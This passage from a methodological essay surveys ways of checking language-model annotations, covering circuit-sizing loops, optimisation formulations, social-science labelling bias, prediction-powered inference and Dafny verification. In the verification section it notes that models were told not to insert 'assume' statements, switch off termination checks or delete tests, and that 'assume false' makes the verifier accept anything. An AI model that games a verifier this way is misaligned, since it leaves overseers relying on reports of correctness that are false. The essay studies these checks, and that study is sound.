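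To test whether the loop tolerates bad data, Bujana and Karsilayan also raised or lowered the four extracted properties by 5%, 10% or 20% before each round. All 18 runs, on two circuits with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, converged. At 20%, each circuit took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 2.4 and 3.8 for clean data. However, the prompts still contained the true measurements, so the model could correct against those. The corruption also affected only numbers, and no experiment gave the model equations with the wrong transistors or the wrong direction of influence, which would have tested the claim about structure.

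The best evidence that the model understood the circuits came from disguised netlists. Bujana and Karsilayan shuffled the device numbers, gave the wires neutral names and removed anything naming the circuit type. Opus 5 still identified all 8 device roles in one circuit and all 18 in another, and needed the same number of rounds as before. It may have recognised familiar circuits from their connections, which would be a legitimate way to get the roles right. Like TopoSizing's label accuracy, this evidence comes from comparison with reference labels, not from convergence.

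On the 65 nm gain-boosted amplifier, Opus 5 converged in all five runs, while four weaker models failed in all 18 of theirs. One of them, OpenAI's o3, diagnosed faults correctly and proposed sensible fixes, but it kept meeting some targets at the expense of others. Bujana and Karsilayan note that every converged run passed the audit, whichever model produced it, and infer that the weaker models could read the circuits but failed at revising several things at once.

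They may be right, but the audit can't show it because it left out the failed runs. If the equations in those runs were sound, convergence depends on skill at revision, and failing to converge is poor evidence of a structural mistake. If the equations had structural mistakes, the explanation for the weaker models' failures is wrong. Auditing the failed runs in the same way would show which is true.

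A loop could also choose its measurements to test the annotation. Bujana and Karsilayan's loop simulates only the design that the current equations recommend, because its purpose is to meet the specification. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, picks experiments that help distinguish rival hypotheses. On three benchmarks, it recovered the true structure more often than earlier methods, and with fewer experiments. Otherwise, a program that chooses its data using a wrong model may keep sampling the regions that the model already rates as informative (*Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, 2026).

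### Finding the fault after a failure

A sizing run can fail because the annotation is wrong, but also because the optimiser stopped too early, the simulator had the wrong settings, or no design could meet the specification. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment can't test a hypothesis in isolation, because a physicist has to combine it with other assumptions to predict anything. A failed prediction shows only that something in the combination is wrong. One of his examples was the discovery that light travels more slowly in water than in air. The particle theory of light predicted the opposite, but the mistake could have been in one of the theory's other assumptions rather than the idea that light consists of particles.

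The philosopher W. V. Quine took the argument further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), holding that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Similarly, on a small scale, an engineer can keep a sizing equation that doesn't match the simulator by adding a correction constant to it.

A failed run may be weak evidence that the annotation is wrong until someone rules out the other explanations. Suppose a run succeeds only if the annotation, the optimiser, the simulator and the specification are all sound, and each is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others. The run then succeeds 66% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the annotation is wrong rises from 10% to only 29%. If an engineer then confirms that the other three are sound, it rises to 100%.

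A loop that revises its own annotations needs a way to decide what to change after a bad run. *AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's account of a circuit to decide which sizes to search. For one amplifier, the model judged one width less important and fixed it, which helped to cut the search from 6,561 combinations to 80. If the search stalls or finds no acceptable design, the model can widen the ranges, let more sizes vary or revise its account of the circuit, but the failure alone doesn't show which of these is needed.

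Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart. A watchmaker can remove the wheels of a stopped watch and examine each one. Software is more like the watch, and researchers can take it apart in two ways.

Replacing one part of a loop and keeping the rest can help show where the difficulty lies. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the programmer and changed where the rules came from. With GPT-4's own condensed rules, it solved 30 of the 100 puzzles. When a person picked out a correct rule from GPT-4's candidates, where there was one, it solved 33. With rules that people had written, it solved 45. More than half of the puzzles remained unsolved even with human-written rules, so much of the difficulty lay in turning a rule into a program. A correct rule can fail at this step because its wording is misinterpreted. In one case, GPT-4 misunderstood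 a person's phrase "color pattern" but wrote a correct program from its own description of a "3x3 colored square".

Qiu and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed what applied them. On a test of translating made-up commands, an ordinary program that applied GPT-4's rules solved more than 80% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the same rules. Someone who saw only GPT-4's score might have concluded that the rules were bad.

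The other approach is ablation, as in the TopoSizing experiments. Bujana and Karsilayan removed different kinds of information from the prompts. These are the results for Opus 5 on the 65 nm gain-boosted amplifier, with rounds averaged over the runs that converged:

| Information removed | Runs converged | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 7.4 |
| Calibrated transistor data | 5 of 5 | 4.0 |
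| Log of earlier rounds, and comparison of predictions with measurements | 3 of 5 | 6.0 |
| Step-by-step design method, plus the log and comparison | 4 of 5 | 6.5 |
| All of the above | 5 of 5 | 11.0 |

Bujana and Karsilayan take this to show that the log and the design method make the loop more reliable. The evidence is weak, because the version with everything removed converged every time, and with five runs each, one or two failures could easily be chance. On the four other circuits in this experiment, every Opus 5 run converged whatever they removed. Removing the calibrated data clearly made the predictions worse, with a median bandwidth error after the first round of 38.5%, against 18.5% with the full prompts, but every run without the data still converged.

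The clearest result came from an experiment without the language model, in which Bujana and Karsilayan wrote a fixed set of equations by hand and solved them again each round with fresh calibration data. No run converged within 30 rounds. The best run met 10 of the 12 targets but later fell to 7. The hand-written equations were probably structurally sound, though Bujana and Karsilayan don't report checking this. If they were, sound structure and good data were not enough without revision. But the experiment changed both the source of the equations and whether they were revised. Keeping the model's own first equations fixed would have separated the two effects.

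### When a solver answers the wrong question

In the sizing loop, an engineer provides the specification, so a design that passes at least meets the right targets. In optimisation modelling, a language model also writes the requirements. A company might describe in words which warehouses it could open and which customers they would serve. The language model turns this description into variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise, and a standard solver finds the best answer. The formulation is the annotation, and the solver can find the best answer to it even if it misrepresents the company's problem.

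In an example from *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the formulation left out the constraint that goods can ship only from open warehouses. The solver ran without errors and returned a plan in which warehouse 5 was closed but still supplied 90 units to a customer. A successful run is especially misleading in such cases because leaving out a constraint can never make the optimum worse, so a wrong formulation may appear to give a better result than the right one.

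Opt-Verifier adds two checks that language models perform. The first translates the formulation back into a description of its structure and compares this with a structure drawn from the original problem. The second describes the solver's answer in words and looks for absurdities, such as goods leaving a closed warehouse. The model then revises the formulation using the comments from these checks.

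Liu and colleagues ran a mutation test, which measures how well these checks catch planted errors. They wrote correct formulations for 30 industrial problems, then made nine faulty versions of each by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. The checks scored between 83% and 93% on a measure they call precision in one place and accuracy in another. On either measure, a check that rejected every formulation would score 90%, because nine in ten were faulty. The scores are therefore of little use for judging how well the checks distinguish correct formulations from faulty ones.

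A more useful test used mistakes that language models had actually made. The structural check caught 67% of the errors in constraints, the kind of error in the warehouse example, and the check on the solver's answer caught 79%. For errors in the objective, the rates were 89% and 94%.

The loop is still useful. On the industrial problems, GPT-4o mini found the right optimum 24% of the time with a plain prompt and 45% of the time with Opt-Verifier. Removing the structural check lowered the latter figure to 29%, while removing the check on answers lowered it to 41%, so the structural check contributed more here. Calculating these figures requires knowing the right optimum in advance. Even with both checks, more than half of the final answers were wrong, and a solver's report of success would not have shown which ones.

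### Suggestions that only start a search

Engineers can also use a model's output without claiming that it is true. Senthilkumar and Menzies (2026) do this in *From Brittle to Robust* for tasks such as choosing software settings that balance speed against cost. Their method, SynthCore, shows a model a few settings sorted into better and worse and asks for one that would beat them all. It then finds the setting closest to the model's suggestion in a table of known results. It repeats this process in fresh sessions and returns the best setting found. Senthilkumar and Menzies describe language models as "generative seeds" for a search, not as oracles. They check whether the suggestions lead to good settings without asking whether each one is correct.

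Senthilkumar and Menzies tested SynthCore on 49 tasks and grouped the methods on each task by statistical rank. In earlier tests on the largest tasks, those with more than 11 settings to choose, their method of asking the model once reached the top rank 53% of the time, while a Gaussian-process search without a language model always did. In the new tests, SynthCore reached the top rank on 71% of the 19 tasks of this size, and the Gaussian process did on 68%. Senthilkumar and Menzies call their results "definitive superiority" for language models, but the gap between these two methods is less than one task.

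A single top rank on a medium-sized task is only modest evidence that the model's suggestions were good, because random choice reached the top rank on those tasks 31% of the time, compared with 85% for SynthCore. On the largest tasks, random choice never reached it, so a top rank there is much harder to get by luck. But the Gaussian process reached it almost as often as SynthCore without any suggestions from a language model.

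## The case for comparing annotations with a trusted reference

A circuit simulator's results for a design don't depend on how anyone has labelled its transistors. Much of social science has no test that is independent of the labels in this way. Suppose a political scientist has a language model label 100,000 posts as hate speech or not, then runs a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with others, to see whether the share of hate speech differs between parties. The regression is the downstream task, and the labels are its data. It will produce an estimate and a margin of error from any set of labels, including random ones. A statistically significant result means that the labels differ between the parties by more than chance would usually produce. This could be because the posts differ or because the model makes different mistakes on each party's posts.

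People who hold the second view conclude that someone has to compare the labels with a trusted reference for each new task. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tested GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published social science. The data came from password-protected archives, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Its median accuracy was 85%, but on nine tasks it missed more than half of the true cases, produced more false positives than true positives, or both. Even within one collection of political speeches, its F1 score was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the argument for checking each task rests on this variation between tasks, which an average score hides.

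### How mistakes change a measured share

The simplest downstream task is to estimate what share of texts have some property. Call the true share s. The model correctly marks some fraction of the texts that have the property (the true-positive rate) and wrongly marks some fraction of those that don't (the false-positive rate). Then

measured share = (true-positive rate) × s + (false-positive rate) × (1 − s)

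A model with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 is 90% accurate. If 10% of posts are hate speech, the model labels 18% of posts as hate speech, 9% correctly and 9% wrongly. If the true share is 50%, the measured share is also 50%, because the false positives and false negatives cancel out. The gap between the measured share and the true share is called misclassification bias. Labelling more posts narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure but doesn't reduce the bias.

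The same arithmetic can make a good diagnostic program look bad. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated hospitals that test such a program against labels that a language model extracted from radiology reports. In one scenario, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The model correctly labels all 1,000 as having it, but also mislabels 900 (10%) of the healthy patients. A perfect diagnostic program flags only the 1,000 patients who have the disease, so it appears to catch 53% of the 1,900 labelled cases.

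### Errors that depend on another variable

Researchers often care more about a difference between two groups than about a single share. If the model has the same error rates in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). With the rates above, a 10-point difference shrinks to 8 points, which is fairly harmless because the direction is still right.

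The problem is much worse if the error rates differ between the groups. Suppose the true-positive rate is 90% in both, but the false-positive rate is 5% in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because people in group B use more slang that the model mistakes for abuse.

| | True share in A | True share in B | Measured share in A | Measured share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference | 20% | 20% | 22% | 30% |
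| Real difference | 30% | 20% | 30.5% | 30% |

The labels are about 90% accurate in both rows, but in the first they create a false 8-point difference between the groups, and in the second they hide a real 10-point one. With 1,000 posts in each group, the false difference would be about four times its standard error, so it would easily pass a significance test.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a model's annotations shift in response to cues about prestige, which could distort any comparison between famous and obscure firms. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes some models as too lenient, which makes an online community look safer than it is, and others as too neutral, which makes public opinion look less polarised. Because the direction of the error varies by model, a researcher who changes models halfway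 through a project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### LLM hacking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often relying on language-model annotations leads to wrong conclusions. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings produces a wrong finding, whether or not the researcher intended it. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

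Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct.

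| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B (smallest model size) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none (Type I) | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show (Type II) | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction (Type S) | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The first rate is a share of the hypotheses with no difference, and the next two are shares of the hypotheses with a difference. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which weights both kinds of hypothesis equally. It was about 31% for the strongest models. Baumann and colleagues counted errors in size (Type M) separately. When GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was still off by about 40% on average.

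A significant result from such labels is therefore weak evidence even about the hypothesis being tested. If half of all hypotheses are true, a significant result from GPT-4o's labels would match the result from human labels, including its direction, about 68% of the time.

Accurate labels didn't guarantee sound conclusions either. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.96 but led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, and on another, labels with a score of 0.93 did so 50% of the time. The factors Baumann and colleagues tested, including the task, the model and the F1 score, together explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions. High agreement among human annotators also didn't predict a low risk of wrong conclusions.

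They also measured how often a researcher could reach a preferred conclusion by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. At least one combination hid the difference for 98.1% of the real differences, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could invent a difference in about 70% of cases and hide a real one in 68% of cases. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since each task had at least 90 combinations. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion in more than 96% of cases, but a researcher with only the model labels can't tell which one.

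Part of the 31% comes from borderline cases. When the human labels fell just short of a significant difference, model labels produced one nearly 70% of the time, and some of these "errors" are two noisy tests falling on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the human result. They also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so both human and model labels may be less reliable in a real project.

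The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Stronger models had lower risks in these tests, so 31% probably overstates the risk for today's best. But the improvement was slowing. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk of the Llama models only from 37% to 32%. Even a few errors can also do a lot of damage if they are concentrated in one group.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

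A researcher doesn't have to choose between trusting the model's labels and throwing them away. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, experts label a small random sample, and the researcher uses it to estimate how far the model's labels are off:

corrected share = (model's share in all texts) + (experts' share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

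Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 texts positive. In a random sample of 500 of them, the model labels 32% positive and experts label 26% positive. The model's share is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 + (0.26 − 0.32) = 0.24.

This works because the experts label a random sample. The average mistake in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average mistake in the whole collection, whatever kind of mistakes the model makes, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the model works or where it fails. The estimate could be biased if the experts labelled only the texts that came first or looked easiest. The idea is much older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace their formula to the difference estimator, a standard tool in survey sampling, and extend it to medians, regressions and other quantities.

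Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, does something similar for regressions in which the label is the outcome. It lets researchers send some texts to experts more often than others, such as those the model finds hard. The only condition is that they know each text's probability π of selection and that it is never zero. Each text then gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (expert label − prediction)

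Here R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not. The prediction comes from a second program, which learns to predict expert labels from the model's labels and other information about the text. If experts label 5% of texts at random, π is 0.05, so each mistake they find counts 20 times to account for similar mistakes in the texts they didn't label. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. This also corrects for mistakes that depend on another variable, because the expert-labelled sample shows where those mistakes are concentrated.

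The corrected values can't be used to judge individual texts. If the prediction for a post is 0.9 and the expert label is 0, its corrected value is 0.9 − 20 × 0.9, or −17.1. The average over many texts is still right, and a regression needs only averages. Egami and colleagues say that their method doesn't classify individual documents. A random sample can therefore support a claim about how often a model's labels are right, but it can't show that the label on a particular transistor or document is right unless an expert checked that one.

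Egami and colleagues tried the method on 18 datasets. In one, a model's labels for misinformation were 78% accurate. The share of misinformation estimated from those labels alone was 9 percentage points off, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the bias disappeared and the interval contained the true share 96% of the time.

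### What the correction costs in variance

The corrected estimate is less precise than it would be if all 10,000 labels were correct, because it depends on a difference measured in only 500 texts. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as

variance = (variance of the model's mistakes) / n + (variance of the model's labels) / N

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of model labels. N is large, so the first term usually dominates. It depends on how often the model and the experts disagree, which the shares of 32% and 26% don't reveal. The example could involve disagreement on 10% of the texts (8% false positives and 2% false negatives) or on 25% (15.5% and 9.5%).

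| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 500 expert labels alone | 26% | ±3.8 points |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 24% | ±2.9 points |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement | 24% | ±4.4 points |

Using the model's labels alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is biased. If the model and the experts disagree on 10% of the labels, the corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 900 expert labels, so using the model saves about 400 expert labels. The break-even point is a little under 19% disagreement, and at 25% the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

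Later versions of the method avoid this loss. *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, that the program chooses from the data. At λ = 1 the estimate uses the full correction (24% in the example), and at λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels (26%). *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers cases where researchers have no good model and must train one on the same small set of expert labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes software packages that social scientists can use to make such corrections.

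Less bias doesn't always mean a smaller error. In another of Egami and colleagues' datasets, on emotions, estimates from the uncorrected labels were typically off by 2.9 points and the corrected estimates by 3.2. But the uncorrected confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time, compared with 94% after correction. A researcher who wants the closest estimate might prefer the uncorrected labels, but one who needs a reliable margin of error should use the correction.

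Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. The methods differed in how researchers chose texts for humans to label (at random, where the model was least confident, or where another program predicted mistakes). They also differed in how researchers chose the model, and in whether they used the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a correction.

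Mixing human and model labels without correction gave a false positive rate of 30% to 38%, when a sound test should give 5%. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels gave a rate of about 10%. With the same number of human labels, confidence-driven inference, a correction that concentrates human labelling where the model is likely to be wrong, lowered the rate to about 5%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it a lot. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model labels.

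That result is less favourable to the corrections than Egami and colleagues' own. In their study of bills in the US Congress, the corrected estimate's typical error was 14% smaller than with expert labels alone, and 31% smaller when the model had seen five examples. A likely reason is that many of the labels in Baumann and colleagues' tests were poor, and poor labels add little to a sample of human labels. But Baumann and colleagues also find that strong models' labels can help when there are very few human ones.

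### When the reference labels are in doubt

All of this assumes that the reference labels are right. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in those labels. In many tasks people disagree about the correct label, and some questions, such as whether a remark is rude, may have no correct answer.

Models can also influence the humans who are supposed to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw suggestions from GPT-4.

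| | Unaided annotators | Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" (of 200) | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from changes in the reference labels. The suggestions didn't save annotators time, though they made them more confident. Some of the changes may have been real corrections, since unaided annotators often disagreed and may have overlooked themes. The experiment can't show how many were, because it had no third, more trusted set of labels.

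This would undermine the statistical corrections too. If the experts in the earlier example had seen the model's labels first and marked 31% of the sample positive instead of 26%, the corrected share would have been 29%, and the researcher would have concluded that the model was nearly unbiased.

Hiding the model's labels from the annotators removes its most direct influence on them. Experts can also review part of the reference. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. An expert adjudicates a random subset of the human-labelled texts, and these decisions are used to correct the ordinary human labels, which are then used to correct the model's. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. For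 subjective tasks, they define the true label as the one the adjudication procedure would assign. This makes the target clear, but the procedure may not capture what the researcher wants to measure.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses no human labels. It estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement between at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different models. The method assumes that the sets' errors are independent, given the true label and observed features of the text, such as its difficulty. If all the models make the same mistakes for reasons those features don't capture, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. Egami and Shin provide tests that can detect some violations of this assumption, and they say that a researcher has to assume something about either the human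 labels or the model's errors.

### Reconstructing a text from its label

Anne Lundgaard Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, also doubts that human labels deserve their status. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, points out that people tire, interpret instructions differently and, according to one estimate she cites, often use language models themselves when they do crowdwork. She proposes judging a label by whether a model can use it to reconstruct the text:

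1. A model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone.
2. The model writes 100 new passages from the label and a broad description of the original's subject, style and length.
3. A program converts all the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates the average similarity between the original and the new ones.
4. The program repeats the comparison with newly written passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's similarity is lower than 95% of these results.

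When the model labels its own new passages, it must also return the label it started from at least 90% of the time. Passages written from different labels must be clearly different from each other. Otherwise, a model that wrote much the same passage for every label could pass.

This is another downstream test, in which Hansen treats successful reconstruction as evidence that the label is right. Reconstruction is a more relevant task than a regression because the result is compared with the original text. The test caught a clear mistake by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had labelled a passage from a bank's annual report as discussing investments. The passage's similarity was 0.545, below the required 0.590. But the test also rejected a correct label saying that an earnings call discussed technological developments. Hansen describes the test as conservative.

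Her largest application suggests that it is also quite lenient. The model labelled 200 sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative for investors, and human labels already existed. After removing sentences that failed the two conditions, 166 were left:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Label matches the human label (130) | 104 (80%) | 26 |
| Label differs from the human label (36) | 21 (58%) | 15 |

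A pass raises the probability that a label matches the human label only from 78% to 83%. Hansen would object to using the human labels as the standard, because she argues that in some of the 21 cases the model's label reflected something the humans missed. One sentence reported an order for machinery for a new plywood mill. The human annotators labeled it neutral and the model labeled it positive, which is reasonable, since a new mill could well affect a company's share price.

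But the test can't show whether the humans or the model were right. In all 36 disagreements, the humans chose neutral and the model chose positive or negative. The model may be better at detecting good or bad news, or it may have a lower threshold for labeling something positive or negative. If its threshold is lower, it will probably also write mildly positive sentences when asked for positive ones. Those sentences will resemble the original, the model will label them positive again, and they will differ from the ones it writes as neutral. The label then passes every check even if it doesn't match what the researcher meant by "positive".

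Hansen acknowledges an extreme version of this problem. If a model swapped positive and negative when reading texts and swapped them back when writing, its mistakes would cancel out and the test would miss them. She considers such a complete swap highly unlikely, which seems right, but a slightly different idea of a category is much more likely. Hansen notes that a language model uses the same network and learned representations to classify and to write. She takes this as a reason to expect that a good annotator can write from its labels, but it is also a reason to expect a misunderstanding to appear in both tasks.

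The test also doesn't estimate false-positive and false-negative rates, so a researcher can't use it to correct a measured share, as they could with a random sample of human labels. Hansen's method lets a different model write the new passages, which should make shared misunderstandings less common, but her main experiments used the same model for both jobs.

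## The case for checks that a wrong annotation would fail

In Hansen's reconstruction test, 58% of the labels that differed from the human label still passed. People who hold the third view would ask for that figure first, because they think a later success can support an annotation only in proportion to the chance that the check would have caught a wrong one. This view requires measuring how often wrong annotations pass, but not a trusted label for every object. One way to measure this is to plant errors and count how many the check catches.

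### Severe testing

In philosophy, this idea is called severe testing. Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, holds that a claim is well tested if it has passed a test that probably would have exposed any flaws it had. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" when the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

One of her examples is a set of cancer trials at Duke University that relied on a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. The model had done well on test samples, but according to a student who raised the alarm, its developers had dropped more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted it best. When researchers elsewhere repeated the work with the test samples kept separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

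In an earlier essay, *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), Mayo ties severity to particular errors. If a test doesn't detect an error that it very probably would have detected had the error been present, the result is a good sign that the error is absent. A test can therefore be severe for one kind of error and useless for another.

Severity depends on P(success | wrong), which also appears in the updating rule from the first section. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) expresses something close to severity with the same kind of ratio that Aksu uses. But Mayo distinguishes how well tested a claim is from how probable it is. If 99% of a model's annotations are right, passing the lenient check from the first section raises the probability that an annotation is right only to 99.2%. If only 5% are right, an annotation that passes the strict check has passed a fairly severe test but still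 has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Deciding whether to rely on an annotation therefore requires the starting probability as well as the severity.

*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to calculate how likely a result is if the claim is false. The objection is serious because a claim can be false in many ways and a test may catch only some of them. For annotations, a partial answer is to list specific errors, plant them and count how many the check catches. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in program verification.

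### What a program verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets stated conditions for every possible input. This short Dafny program is meant to find the largest number in an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
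  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true of the input, in this case that the array is not empty. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true of the result, in this case that no element is larger than m. Together they form the specification. The `invariant` lines are loop invariants, conditions that hold before the loop starts and after every repetition. The second invariant is that m is at least as large as each of the first i elements. A language model can write all of these lines, which makes them annotations, and the proof is the downstream task.

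The verifier can't run the loop on every possible array, so it uses the invariants to prove three things:

1. The invariants hold before the first repetition, when m is a[0] and i is 1.
2. If they hold before a repetition, they still hold after it.
3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the second invariant covers every element and gives the postcondition.

Suppose a model wrote `a[k] < m` in the invariant instead of `a[k] <= m`. The first step would fail, because `a[0]` isn't smaller than itself. Unless the verifier has a bug, a false invariant can't pass, so a single accepted proof is enough to show the invariants are true.

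A rejected invariant may still be true. It may be too weak to support the second or third step, or the prover may need extra statements to complete the proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), 56% of the 110 Dafny programs needed such statements.

The guarantee also fails if someone adds an unproved assumption. Dafny's verifier takes any `assume` statement as true without proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `assume false` in the right place makes the verifier accept any postcondition. Faria and colleagues told their models not to add `assume` statements, turn off the check that loops end, or delete tests, but they still recommend that a person inspect the results.

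### Postconditions that are too weak

The verifier also proves that the postcondition is true of the program, but people want to know whether it captures what the program is for. The one above doesn't. If the largest element is 5, then 6 is also at least as large as every element. Someone could change `m := a[i]` to `m := a[i] + 1`, and Dafny would still accept the program, which would return 6 for the array 3, 5, 4. The specification needs a second postcondition, that m is one of the elements:

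`ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m`

A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that faulty programs also satisfy it. For example, a sorting routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order", because an empty list has no elements out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

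Language models sometimes write specifications that are too weak. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to require that paired numbers share no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method should swap the case of a letter. The verified postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it.

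A requirement can also hold because its condition never arises. "Every request is eventually acknowledged" is true of a system that never receives a request. This problem is older than language models. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a report from IBM's hardware verification that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first runs, and that trivial truth always pointed to a real problem.

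Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*. They rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and other software converts it to Python. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved only basic properties of them, such as that the program finishes. About 22% of the accepted programs failed the harder of two sets of tests. The model was following its instructions, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either.

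Their own stricter system requires every part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Among programs whose parts all passed, 11.5% (124 of 1,080) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% (229 of 1,545) on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation or the test setup. But a program can also pass the tests with a poor specification. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the second set, only 535 passed all the task set's own checks, which include whether the postcondition rejects known wrong outputs.

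### Specifications written for faulty programs

Giving the model known-faulty programs measures false acceptance more directly. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,403 human solutions to programming-contest problems, 500 correct and 903 faulty. Models read the problem and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for the Frama-C verifier to check.

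| | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that passed (of 500) | 73 (15%) | 126 (25%) | 78 (16%) |
| Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | 83 (9%) | 33 (4%) | 69 (8%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

A specification that captures the problem should fail on a faulty program, so every pass in the second row is a false acceptance. The test's severity depends heavily on which model writes the specification. A pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about seven with GPT-5.5's specifications, but by only 1.6 with GPT-5.4 mini's, even though both used the same verifier.

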